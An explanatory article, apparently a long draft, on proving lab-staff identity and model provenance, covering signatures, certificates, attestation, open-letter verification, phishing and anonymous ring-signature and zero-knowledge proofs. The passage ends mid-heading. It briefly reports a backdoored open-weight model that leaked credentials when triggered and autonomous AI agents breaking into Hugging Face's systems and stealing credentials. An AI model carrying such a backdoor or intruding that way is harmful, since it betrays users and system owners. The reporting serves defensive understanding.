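# Verifying staff identities and signed releases across competing AI developers

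## What has to be proved, and the basic tools

Identity verification among AI developers means checking, with evidence an outsider can test, whether a person belongs to the company they name and whether a model comes from the company whose name it carries. Most of the tools are older than the industry. Digital signatures date from the 1970s, and the certificate format that websites and email still use first appeared in 1988. AI companies have begun to apply these tools to their models because nobody can tell by inspecting a model who produced it or whether someone has since altered it. A model consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, called weights. Some companies publish the weights for anyone to download and modify ("open-weight" models), while others keep them on their own servers and sell access through an online interface, or API.

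### Three separate claims

People often confuse three claims. The employment claim is that a given person works at lab X. The publication claim is that lab X published a given file. The serving claim is that the model now answering a user's questions is the one lab X published. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others, because a real employee can pass on a doctored file, and a company can advertise lab X's model but serve a cheaper one.

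A journalist needs proof of employment when a source describes events inside a lab, and the organisers of an open letter by lab staff need it for every signatory. An evaluator, meaning an outside body that tests models for dangerous abilities, needs it before discussing unpublished results with someone who writes from a personal email address. A lab needs it when a stranger who claims to work for a competitor warns of a security flaw. Asking the employer is not always an option, since a journalist who rings the press office to confirm a source may expose the source.

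The publication claim matters most to users who download a model and run it themselves. Evaluators, rival labs that build on the release, and journalists who receive what look like leaked weights need it too. An evaluator's report on a named model is worthless if the file came from somebody else. Google, which launched version 1.0 of a model-signing library with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, describes a typical route in which one team trains a large model, another adapts it to a task, and a third builds it into an application. The teams may belong to different companies and share the model through public stores such as Hugging Face and Kaggle, and somebody can tamper with it at each step.

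There is already evidence that the serving claim can sometimes be false. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models under their official names without documenting where the answers come from. They traced 17 such services to 187 academic papers, then audited 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers to set questions with those of known models. On a medical benchmark, the resellers' "Gemini-2.5-flash" scored about 37%, against 83.82% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match with another model as support for substitution, not proof of it. That caution is sensible, because tests can also wrongly flag honest providers. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that several existing tests compare a service with the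 claimed model in a single reference configuration, so a provider that merely changes its deployment can appear to have substituted another model. Users who see only answers can't check the model byte by byte, as they could with a file, so they have to infer it from its behaviour or rely on someone with more direct access to the machine running it.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short fingerprint of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a file that yields a fingerprint chosen in advance, or two different files that yield the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file containing only the five letters "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits that begin 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes one byte of the file, but the new fingerprint begins 185f8db3 and has no visible resemblance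 to the first.

Software stores routinely list hashes beside their files. PyPI's page *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, for instance, gives a SHA-256 hash beginning 0655a246 for an early placeholder of that tool. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute its hash and compare it with the listed one. However, whoever controls the page can replace both the file and the listed hash, so the comparison detects little beyond damage in transit. The hash therefore needs its own protection, which a digital signature provides.

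A signer first generates a key pair: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The two operations are

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

Verify(public key, H(m), s) → accept or reject

where H(m) is the hash of the file and s is the signature. The signer publishes m and s. The checker computes H(m) afresh from the file received and runs Verify with the signer's public key.

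*Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, approves three signature techniques, including RSA. For a toy example of RSA, let the public key be (3233, 17) and the private key be (3233, 2753). To keep the arithmetic small, let H(m) be only the first two digits of the hash. For "hello" those are 2c, which is 44 in decimal. The signer raises 44 to the power 2753, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 2381, which is s. The checker raises 2381 to the power 17, divides by 3233 and gets a remainder of 44. This equals H(m), so Verify accepts.

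Suppose someone swaps in the altered file but leaves the signature alone. The new hash starts with hexadecimal 18, which is 24 in decimal. The signature still gives 44, so Verify rejects the file. To pass, the attacker would need a signature that gives 24, and the practical way to make one is with the private exponent 2753. Anyone can work out that exponent here, because 3233 is easy to factor into 61 × 53. Real RSA keys typically use a number with more than 600 digits, which nobody has publicly shown how to factor, and real RSA signatures cover a padded version of the whole hash.

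### Certificates, trust roots, revocation and attestation

Checking a digital signature establishes that whoever held a certain private key signed a certain file, but not who that person was. NIST gives the example of a stranger who signs a message with a valid key pair and claims the message is from the US President. The signature passes the check, so the mathematics gives no protection against this kind of forgery.

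A certificate closes this gap. It is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a given public key belongs to a given name. A CA is a body whose signature on certificates others have agreed to accept. Before signing, the CA should check the applicant's identity and that the applicant holds the matching private key. Without the second check, a company could register a competitor's public key under its own name and then claim to be the source of everything the competitor had signed.

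The checker still needs the CA's public key, which may come in another certificate, signed by another CA. Cooper (2008), in *RFC 5280*, the internet's specification for certificates, describes a certification path, or trust path, as a chain of certificates that leads from a key the checker already holds to the key in question. The chain must start from a trust root, a key that the checker accepts without further proof, perhaps because it came with the computer or because an employer installed it. Everything derived from a trust root is only as reliable as the decision to accept it, and software cannot make that decision unaided. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a guide to signing models with a free signing service, the person who verifies a model must enter the identity of the signer they expect. If they enter the wrong identity, the software will correctly report whether that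 identity signed the model, but they will not learn whether the right one did.

Each certificate has an expiry date, but the CA may have to revoke it earlier. The key may leak, or the employee may leave, which Cooper lists among the ordinary reasons for revocation. In the classic method, the CA publishes a signed list of revoked serial numbers every hour, day or week, and a careful checker fetches a recent copy before accepting a signature. With a weekly list, someone who resigned on Monday can pass as staff for several more days.

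An attestation is a signed statement about how something was made or is running. In remote attestation, hardware produces the statement. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes a computer that starts up in stages. Code fixed in read-only memory measures the next program before launching it, and that program measures the operating system in turn. The machine signs these measurements with a built-in key. A verifier compares them with known good values and reports to the party deciding whether to rely on the machine. The trust root is usually the manufacturer, who vouches that the chip protects its key and measures software correctly. For the serving claim, the machine can sign a measurement of the software it has loaded, which is evidence that its answers alone cannot provide.

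The report can be delivered in two ways. Birkholz and colleagues call the first the passport model, in which the machine gets a result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the second, the background-check model, the party relying on the machine sends the evidence to the verifier. The same choice applies to people. An employee can carry a credential, or an outsider can ask the employer, who then learns that somebody asked.

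### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature under a properly certified key establishes who signed a file (authenticity) and that the file has not changed since (integrity). People can easily assume it proves more.

Authorisation has to be proved separately from identity. An engineer may use a genuine key to sign a release that the company never approved. A verified employee who criticises a new law online is still speaking for themselves, not for the company. A certificate that binds a name to a key does not establish authorisation in either case unless it or an accompanying policy also sets out what the holder may do with the key.

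Authenticity also does not imply safety. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba. When triggered, the model leaked project credentials. If the researchers had signed it with their own key, the signature would have verified correctly as theirs. The same problem affects quantized copies, which are smaller, lower-precision versions of a model. Many people run these instead of the original, and third parties often make them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, observe that a dishonest copier can validly sign a backdoored copy. The signature identifies the copier but does not show whether the copy matches the lab's weights.

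Even a lab's signature on its own file has a limit. Google says users can trust a signed model as long as nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If someone poisoned the model before it was signed, the signature still verifies. Google (2023) had already conceded that signing does not resolve every question a user has about a model.

Behavioural testing still can't replace signatures. In a joint paper reported by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check provenance first and to record a missing signature as an open risk. "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," they write. A backdoor that waits for a rare trigger will pass most tests, so a test result is useful only if the tester and the user can be sure they have the same file.

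### Who might cheat

The weakest adversary is an outside impersonator who has none of the lab's secret keys or credentials and relies on a convincing name, like the person who set up a fake OpenAI repository. Signatures stop this adversary completely if the checker already knows the lab's real key, but often the checker doesn't.

A compromised host is a server that stores or runs the model and that someone else has taken over. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its production systems, taken credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models. An intruder who can rewrite files can also rewrite the hashes printed beside them, but cannot produce the lab's signature unless the signing key is stored on the same machines. A reseller has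 much the same power over users without breaking in, because it can secretly substitute a cheaper model.

Someone who steals a lab's signing key is a worse threat, because the thief's signatures are mathematically indistinguishable from the lab's, and Verify accepts them all. Protection then depends on somebody noticing the misuse and on the revocation reaching the people who rely on the key.

A dishonest insider does not need to steal anything, because they already have real credentials and access. They can alter a model before the lab signs it, sign something without permission, or vouch for a friend who never worked there.

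Finally, a lab may misdescribe its own release, for instance by presenting a model as its own work when it derives from someone else's. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) points out that knowing who released a model does not necessarily establish what went into it. Cryptography cannot ensure that a lab's description is true, but it can make the lab accountable, because a lab that has signed a file together with its description cannot easily deny later that it published both.

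### Why competition makes it harder

One CA for the whole industry would be the simplest arrangement. Every checker would install one trust root, and every lab would get its certificates from that CA. But whoever runs a CA can issue a certificate in anybody's name. If lab A ran it, lab A could certify one of its own keys as lab B's, and every checker would accept releases and staff credentials that lab B had never seen. Lab A could also revoke lab B's certificates during a product launch. The risk of either would be enough for lab B to refuse the arrangement.

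The designers of internet email faced a version of this problem. Their early certificate scheme, as Cooper recounts, made every trust path start from one authority under the Internet Society. The later specification also lets users start from a CA in their own organisation, because in some settings that is the one they trust most. The model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) similarly lets a lab sign under its own private CA, with a bare key or through Sigstore. No lab has to rely on a rival's root, but outsiders must find out which key is the right one for each lab.

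A CA can promptly revoke a departing employee's certificate only if someone tells it about the departure, so a CA shared by several labs would accumulate a record of who had joined and left each one. Competitors could use that record to recruit staff, and attackers could use it to choose people to impersonate or deceive. Labs therefore have good reason to keep the record in-house, but each lab then controls which of its employees outsiders can verify, including those who want to speak about the lab.

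## Proving that someone works at an AI lab

Outsiders can seldom check employment at an AI lab directly, because the company holds the contracts and payroll records. Instead, they check something that normally goes with the job, such as a work email address, a badge or a colleague who will vouch for the person. Contractors have some of these things too, and people who have left may keep others. Evidence of employment also varies widely in how hard it is to fake. An impostor can forge an offer letter in minutes, but has to break into a company account to read mail sent to a work address.

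### Work mailboxes and company logins

To check a mailbox, the checker emails a one-time link to the work address and waits for somebody to click it. A click proves that the person could read mail at that address at that moment, but not their name, job title or terms of employment. The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* page, where academics add their names to a public statement, offers a badge that reads "verified email at" followed by the university's domain. The badge is right to describe only the email as verified, since, according to the declaration's *Verify by Email* page, signers type in their own display name after clicking and can edit the affiliation that the form suggests. The link lasts 20 minutes, and institutional mail filters sometimes hold it back, so some real academics will fail at the first attempt.

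An attacker needs a stolen password, an unlocked laptop or help from a company mail administrator to pass a mailbox check. An administrator can also create an address for a person who does not exist, so the check gives no protection against the employer itself. The checker has to compare the domain letter by letter, because anyone can register a similar one for a few dollars.

The person can also prove control of a work email account by sending a message from it. Most company mail servers attach a digital signature called DKIM to outgoing messages, and anyone can check it against a public key in the company's domain records. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab used DKIM in a tool it built with Psst, an organisation that supports whistleblowers. The tool gives the user a unique code that looks like a grocery list. The user emails the list from the work account, and a server checks both the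 signature and the code. Without the code, somebody could submit an old email from a real employee, since the signature stays on a message permanently.

A company login gives similar evidence. With single sign-on, an outside website sends the visitor to the employer's login page, and the employer's server returns a signed statement that the visitor has an active account. An impostor needs the password and usually a second factor, such as a security key, or must hijack an employee's open session. But the employer takes part in every check, so a lab can block the outside site or see in its logs which employees used it. This makes the method poorly suited to a letter criticising the lab. ASML also built a check on whether a user's connection comes from the company's network. A contractor, or an intruder with remote access, would pass this check as easily as an engineer.

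A company mailbox or login does not reliably distinguish employees from contractors, who often have accounts on the same systems. Microsoft has long put "v-" at the start of contractors' addresses, but this only helps outsiders who know the convention. People who have left fail a new check once the company closes their account, but the result of an old check can persist after the job ends. Another ASML tool confirms that a LinkedIn profile lists a verified work email, and ASML presents its email tools as evidence of "current or former ownership" of an address. A checker who needs to confirm current employment should ask for a fresh message or login.

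### Badges, offer letters, colleagues and staff pages

A badge shows that the company once gave its holder access to a building. Someone checking it over the internet sees only a photograph, which anyone with a picture of a real badge and some editing software can fake. A checker who knows the company's badge designs may be able to tell employees from contractors. Google, for example, has given employees white badges and contractors red ones. People normally return their badges when they leave the company, but they can keep a photograph.

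An offer letter is even weaker evidence of a current job. The person may have declined the offer, left since, or edited somebody else's letter. They may also have been fooled themselves, because job scammers send out fake offers in the names of AI companies. A recent payslip is better evidence, though it is just as easy to edit, and a contractor's payslip will usually carry an agency's name. Documents are most useful for former staff, who no longer have a company account to test.

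A colleague who works beside a person can supply much of what accounts and documents leave out, such as whether the person is a contractor, what they do and whether they left last month. But the checker first has to verify the colleague, and an impostor needs only one employee who will lie, or who will vouch for a stranger from an online chat. Requiring two colleagues from different teams makes this harder for the impostor. People who meet to sign one another's keys do this kind of vouching formally. Vouching has another drawback for a journalist's source, because every colleague who confirms the story also learns that somebody is talking.

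A public staff page proves that the company acknowledges an employee of that name. It does not show that a message from a personal address came from that employee, and an impostor can use the page to choose a name. The checker can contact the listed person at a known work address and ask whether they sent the message. Staff pages often leave out contractors and most ordinary employees, so a missing name proves little. A listed name may also be out of date, because companies can be slow to remove people who have left.

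### Letters signed across rival labs

In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged both companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The signers argued that officials were playing the companies off against each other, and that this could work only if each company's staff didn't know where the others stood. The letter was therefore useful only if the names on it belonged to real employees.

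An early count in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* put the letter at more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, with roughly half of the signers named. By 4 March, 857 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees had signed, according to ZDNet Korea's *앤트로픽 퇴출 역풍...구글·오픈AI, 군사적 활용 반대 한 목소리* (2026).

The organisers verified signers through their Google or OpenAI email addresses or through documents, which they reviewed by hand. Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* reported that every signer had to prove control of a company email address. That cannot have been the only method, because Clubic also reported that former employees had signed, and they would normally have lost their addresses.

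The organisers also kept a log of their errors. A bug let through one false signature, which they removed within ten minutes, and two people signed twice. Three errors among the 957 signatures of early March is a rate of about 0.3%, which is low for a volunteer effort. The true rate may be higher, because the log includes only errors that somebody noticed. The bug also shows that an attacker may not need a mailbox if the verification software has a flaw. Duplicates are predictable on any such list, because one person may have several addresses that lead to the same inbox, or may submit a document after the email check seems to have failed.

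"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had signers from more companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, if that becomes necessary. Each signer had to show a corporate email address or other proof of employment. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, with 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from other companies. The letter's page, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later showed 1,171 signers, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 by the next day.

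The page describes all of its signers as employees of frontier AI companies, but the saved list lists one signer as a consultant to Anthropic, and another gives the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, as an employer. The named signers also include "Roon", a pseudonym that an OpenAI employee uses online. These entries don't necessarily mean that verification failed, since a consultant may well have a company mailbox and the organisers may know who Roon is. But readers can't tell which entries rest on a legal name and an employment contract.

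A company email address also doesn't show that its holder works on AI. Nearly everyone at Anthropic or OpenAI works for an AI developer in some capacity, but the list includes recruiters and sales staff. Well over 100,000 people work at Google, most of them on other products. The Meta signers include a network engineer, a content producer and a software engineer from Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets. They are all entitled to sign a letter from employees, but a journalist who wants to quote one of them as an AI researcher has to check the job title separately.

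The two letters also carried different risks for signers. In February, staff were publicly pressing their own employers. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the July letter and that Anthropic's chief executive signed it. An employee of either company therefore had much less reason to worry about a confirmation email in its mail system, although 267 people still preferred not to give their names.

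Much of this work remains manual, as an earlier case shows. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the launch it built a system that required signers to confirm their work email. Some real signers never clicked the confirmation link, so staff made the email more conspicuous and added a notice to the form telling people to expect it. When staff could not confidently connect an address with the person named, someone had to look into the submission. The organisers also decided case by case whether a signer was prominent enough to be listed, and new names took days to appear.

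The Center had a harder task than the organisers of the lab letters. Its statement drew authority from particular well-known people at many institutions, so it had to establish that those people had personally signed. For "We Will Not Be Divided", the organisers had to recognise only two companies' domains, and a mistake over one engineer's name would hardly have changed the letter's message. A mailbox check works for counting how many employees agree with a letter, but to confirm that a particular person agrees, the checker also has to match the name to the address or ask the person.

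Publishing names helps catch errors, because people whose names have been misused, or their colleagues, can notice and object. It also gives attackers a directory. The copy of "Pacing the Frontier" lists 867 people with their employers, many with job titles, and it will stay the same when those people change jobs or ask the organisers to remove their names.

### Impostors and phishing

Much of the documented impersonation of AI lab staff involves fake recruiters. Essential AI, a US model developer, warns that fraudsters make job offers in its name and ask for social security numbers, bank details or payments. It tells applicants to assume that any offer from outside its email domain is fake. But the notice spells that domain two ways, one of which misspells the company's name as "essantial". An applicant who relied on the misspelled version would reject the real recruiters and trust whoever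 registered that domain.

Even a correct rule about domains tends to need exceptions. Anthropic says in its job advertisements that its recruiters write only from its own domain, but that outside agencies may sometimes recruit on its behalf. Like contractors, agency recruiters have real authority but write from another company's address. The applicant can write to Anthropic at an address from its website and ask whether the agency works for it.

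A valid mail signature does not help if the recipient overlooks the domain. In 2024 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign in which attackers posing as OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people to update their ChatGPT payment details. The messages passed the DKIM check because the attackers had correctly signed them for the domain they came from, which had nothing to do with OpenAI.

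Attackers sometimes take over real accounts. In 2023 and 2024, scammers hijacked the X accounts of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, and used them to advertise a fake OpenAI cryptocurrency. Checking either account's name, history and followers would not have revealed the takeover.

Attackers also target lab staff. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that a group it called SweetSpecter, which it suspected was based in China, had emailed employees at their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file containing malware that could take control of the recipient's computer. OpenAI said its filters had blocked the emails to work addresses. If the malware had run on a computer logged in to the employee's work account, the attackers could probably have read the employee's mail, clicked a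 confirmation link, and signed a letter or approached a journalist as that person. A checker can reduce this risk by confirming through a second channel that the attacker is unlikely to control, such as a video call with someone who already knows the employee.

### Real jobs under false names

All of these checks depend on the employer knowing whom it has hired, and North Korean IT workers have shown that it may not. They apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, do the work, and send much of the pay to the North Korean government. The best-documented cases are from outside the AI labs.

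In July 2024 KnowBe4, a US company that trains office workers to recognise scams, said it had hired an impostor as a software engineer for its internal AI team. Its staff had interviewed the applicant by video four times. The background check came back clean because the applicant used a real American's stolen identity, and the photograph on file was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 discovered the fraud when the new employee's workstation began to load malware.

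The method works on a large scale. In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept the employers' laptops at her home so that workers logging in from abroad appeared to be in the United States. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million. Anthropic reported the same year that North Korean workers, including some who could not otherwise write basic code or professional English, were using Claude to pass technical interviews and keep their jobs.

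Until the employer finds out, such a worker can pass every check an outsider is likely to make. The mailbox, login and payslip are real, and colleagues will vouch for the person in good faith. The account does belong to someone on the company's payroll, but the worker is not the person named on the contract. An open letter that counts employees could arguably count such a signer. An evaluator about to share unpublished results, or a lab relying on a competitor's employee to handle a security flaw discreetly, also needs the employee to be the person named on the contract. An outsider can do little to check this without asking for government ID or meeting the person.

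### How labs check outside researchers

Labs do ask for government ID from outsiders who want access to restricted models. The main programmes are for security research, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws is useful to both defenders and criminals.

OpenAI runs a scheme called Daybreak Access, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, with two tiers named Blue and Red. Individuals need an eligible plan, identity verification and hardware security keys. The verification includes a government ID check and "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to the standard level of model access. The passkey is a private key that stays inside a physical device and signs a fresh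 challenge at each login. It works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect anything reusable. This makes it harder for somebody else to use the account after the ID check, which establishes who the applicant is only on the day it is done.

Organisations fill in a form about their identity and professional purpose. OpenAI says that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse and that it combines them with its other safeguards. This expectation is realistic because the same wording can describe both a penetration test (an authorised attack on a client's systems) and a real attack.

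Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic explains that users outside the programme can ask its generally available models to review code, find flaws in their own software or help patch known ones. Requests to analyse malware or test whether an exploit works may be blocked. The programme began with a single level of access to the Opus and Sonnet models. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced an expansion, and there are now three tiers, which also include the more capable Mythos models.

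The process can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher's blog, describes a block in the morning and approval the same afternoon. The author calls the programme a front door for people who do this work "under their own name". A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym, as many in security do, may therefore have to give Anthropic their real name.

Independent researchers face other obstacles. Organisations that use Anthropic's developer console or its Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, but Anthropic lists the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans as eligible only for the Defense Access tier. In the console, Anthropic issues each grant to an organisation and requires an administrator or owner to apply. This is easy for someone who runs a one-person account but awkward for a junior employee whose manager sees no need to apply. Under an earlier version of the terms, the programme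 was free but members had to let Anthropic retain their data, so researchers who had promised clients that nobody would store their code would have had to keep that work out of the programme.

OpenAI's contract for organisations may be the biggest deterrent for small firms. If someone uses the approved credentials in a way that breaks the programme's terms, and a third party makes a claim over it, the customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities and legal fees. OpenAI also removes the usual limits on the customer's liability for such claims, and exempts only government bodies that cannot legally agree to this. The clause refers to "any use" of the credentials, so as written it could cover use by a thief. A bank can insure against that, but a two-person consultancy might reasonably decide the access is not worth the risk.

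Foreign researchers may fail verification before anyone considers their work. To verify an organisation that uses its API, OpenAI requires an original, physical government ID from a country or territory on its list, and may also ask for a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which is inconvenient for a freelancer with two clients, and repeated attempts may lead to a block. OpenAI may also check the organisation against business registers or tax records, which favours places where such records are easy to consult. OpenAI's separate help page about ID requests, *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, rules out exceptions. A skilled researcher with an expired passport, or with citizenship of an unlisted country, has no obvious way to use a university's letter or a colleague's word instead.

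Passing the checks does not guarantee access either. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all users for several weeks. OpenAI then had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and limit access by tier, because officials judged its abilities similar to those that had prompted the restrictions on Anthropic. Researchers outside the United States have particular reason to worry about such controls, and proving their identity does not remove that uncertainty.

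## Proving employment without giving a name

An employee who wants to criticise their lab, or sign a letter their manager might dislike, may want to prove that they work there without anyone learning who they are. The anonymity set is the group of people who, as far as an observer can tell, could have made the statement. A mailbox check alone can't keep the employee anonymous, because whoever runs it sees the address.

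### Trusting an organiser

The simplest solution is to let one trusted person see the evidence. "We Will Not Be Divided", the February 2026 letter by Google and OpenAI staff, used this method for signers who withheld their names. A single reviewer looked at each anonymous signer's proof of employment, and the organisers deleted the personal data within 24 hours. After that, they could no longer tell whether someone had signed twice.

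The organisers therefore hold the names for up to a day, and both employers might like to see them. An intruder could copy them, a court could order the organisers to hand them over, or the reviewer could reveal them. Signers cannot check that the organisers have deleted the names, and deletion does not remove copies held elsewhere, such as a confirmation email in a company's mail system.

Readers also have to trust the organisers, because a false entry that reads "anonymous, OpenAI" misuses nobody's name, so nobody will object. The organisers can't safely catch duplicates by keeping a plain hash of each email address. Work addresses follow predictable patterns, so anyone with the hashes and a staff list could hash every likely address and look for matches.

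### Ring signatures

Cryptography can remove the need to show anyone a name. In *How to Leak a Secret*, first published in 2001, Rivest, Shamir and Tauman (2006) imagine a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's misconduct. An ordinary digital signature would identify the source, and an unsigned tip would carry no authority. They propose a ring signature, which proves that the holder of one of several listed keys signed the message without revealing which holder it was. If the message arrives through an anonymous channel, the journalist cannot name the source even under a court order. Group signatures, an older method, have a manager who issues the keys and can identify a signer. At an AI lab, that manager would probably be the employer.

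The original scheme used RSA. *On Monero's Ring Signatures* (2022) describes a later version that is easier to follow. It starts from a public point G on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Each person's private key is a secret number x, and their public key is the point P = xG, which is x copies of G added together. Computing P from x is easy, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to compute x from P.

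The signer lists n public keys, including their own. Each person on the list gets a number c(i), called a challenge, and a number s(i), called a response. The following rule connects each person to the next, and the last person to the first:

c(i+1) = H(m, s(i)G + c(i)P(i))

Here m is the message and H is a hash function, which in practice also takes in the list of keys. The signer, at position j, picks a secret random number k and computes the next person's challenge as H(m, kG). For that person the signer makes up a random response, and the rule gives the following challenge. The signer continues round the list until the rule produces their own challenge, c(j), and then closes the chain with

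s(j) = k − c(j)x(j)

This makes s(j)G + c(j)P(j) equal to kG, so the rule gives the challenge the signer started from. The signer could choose everyone else's responses freely because each next challenge was not yet fixed. At the signer's own position, both challenges are already fixed. Finding a response that fits them requires the private key x(j), so an outsider with none of the private keys cannot close the chain.

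The signer needs only the public keys of the other people on the list. They do not have to agree or take part, and they may never find out that their keys were used.

### A three-person example

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work at a lab and Ben signs. To keep the numbers small, this example uses remainders after division by 23 instead of the curve, with G = 5. The message is 3, and the toy hash squares its input, adds the message and takes the remainder. The private keys are 3 for Ana, 7 for Ben and 11 for Chloe, which give public keys of 15, 12 and 9.

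Ben picks k = 6. Then kG is 30, which leaves 7, and Chloe's challenge is 7² + 3 = 52, which leaves 6. He makes up a response of 13 for Chloe, and the rule gives Ana a challenge of 19. He makes up 14 for Ana and gets his own challenge, 11. He then uses his private key to compute the closing response, 6 − 11 × 7 = −71, which leaves 21.

Ben publishes Ana's challenge, 19, and the three responses. A checker works through the list from there:

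| Person | Public key | Challenge | Response | Value to hash | Next challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 19 | 14 | 14×5 + 19×15 = 355, leaves 10 | 10² + 3 = 103, leaves 11 |
| Ben | 12 | 11 | 21 | 21×5 + 11×12 = 237, leaves 7 | 7² + 3 = 52, leaves 6 |
| Chloe | 9 | 6 | 13 | 13×5 + 6×9 = 119, leaves 4 | 4² + 3 = 19 |

The chain returns to 19, so the checker accepts. If someone changes the message from 3 to 4, the chain ends at 22 instead and the checker rejects it.

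Ana would have published the same four numbers if she had started with k = 2 and made up the responses 21 and 13 for the others. So would Chloe, with k = 10. Even someone who later obtained all three private keys could not tell who had signed. Rivest and colleagues prove that their own scheme gives this kind of protection against an adversary with unlimited computing power. They also describe a variant in which the signer makes up the other responses from a secret seed and can later reveal it to prove authorship. This suits a source who may want credit one day, but the protection is weaker, and an employer who finds the seed can identify the source.

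### Proofs from a company login

A ring signature needs a public key for every colleague on the list. A zero-knowledge proof can instead use evidence that employees already have. It lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else about the evidence behind it.

StealthNote, a public message board, uses company logins to let users prove where they work without giving their names. mempirate (2025), a pseudonymous developer, explains how it works. The user's browser creates a temporary key pair and asks Google to log the user in, putting the public key in the request's field for a one-off value. Google returns a signed token that contains this key and the user's work email address. The browser then produces a zero-knowledge proof that Google signed the token, that the address ends in the company's domain and that the token contains the temporary public key. The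 proof hides the rest of the address. The user then signs the message with the temporary private key.

Lisa A. (2025) writes in *StealthNote* that the token never leaves the user's device and that readers can check the proof in their own browsers. The site's operator can refuse or remove a post but cannot forge one that passes this check. The method works only for organisations whose staff have Google Workspace accounts, and it proves no more about a person's job than a company login does.

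A flaw in the surrounding software can undermine a sound proof. *zkLogin*, by Celi, analyses a related system that lets people approve cryptocurrency transactions with an ordinary login. The system's proof program searched tokens for pieces of text without checking that the whole token was well formed, so it accepted tokens with two conflicting values for the same field. The reference software also accepted any login service whose address matched a certain Amazon pattern, and an attacker could set up such a service. The deployments Celi examined sent whole tokens to an outside server to generate the proofs. StealthNote avoids this last problem by generating its proofs in the browser, but anyone who relies on a similar tool should ask which login services it accepts and how it reads their tokens.

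Zero-knowledge proofs also help with long lists, because the size of a ring signature grows with the number of people listed. The list can instead be put in a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole list. In a list of n people, a member can prove that their entry is in the tree with about log₂(n) hashes, which is 10 for 1,000 employees and 17 for 100,000. A zero-knowledge proof hides which entry is theirs. Whoever compiles the list still decides who counts as an employee.

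### Stopping one person from counting as several

With basic ring signatures, one employee could sign a letter 50 times and look like 50 people. StealthNote's checks, as mempirate describes them, don't prevent this either, since ten posts under ten temporary keys could come from ten employees or from one.

A linkable ring signature adds a tag:

T = x · Hp(P)

Hp is a hash function that turns the signer's public key into another point on the curve. The same private key always gives the same tag, so an organiser can count distinct tags. The chain of challenges also includes the tag, which stops a signer from inventing a new one each time. If Hp merely multiplied G by a publicly computable number h(P), the tag would equal h(P) · P, and anyone could identify the signer by computing this value for each person on the list.

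This tag also links everything an employee signs with that key. In *BioBind* (2026), the tag depends on the application as well as the member's secret. If each letter counts as a separate application, its organisers can detect duplicate signatures, but nobody can match its signers to those of another letter.

Tags weaken the signer's protection. Anyone who obtains a private key can recompute its tag and check whether that key signed the letter. An employer could also identify the signer without stealing any keys, by ordering everyone on the list to sign a harmless test message for the same letter and looking for the matching tag. This test doesn't work on a basic ring signature, which has no tag. An open letter that relies on its number of signers needs tags, but a lone whistleblower is safer without them. Because each tag is tied to a key rather than a person, tags stop duplicate signing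 only if each employee has just one key on the list.

### How observers can narrow the set

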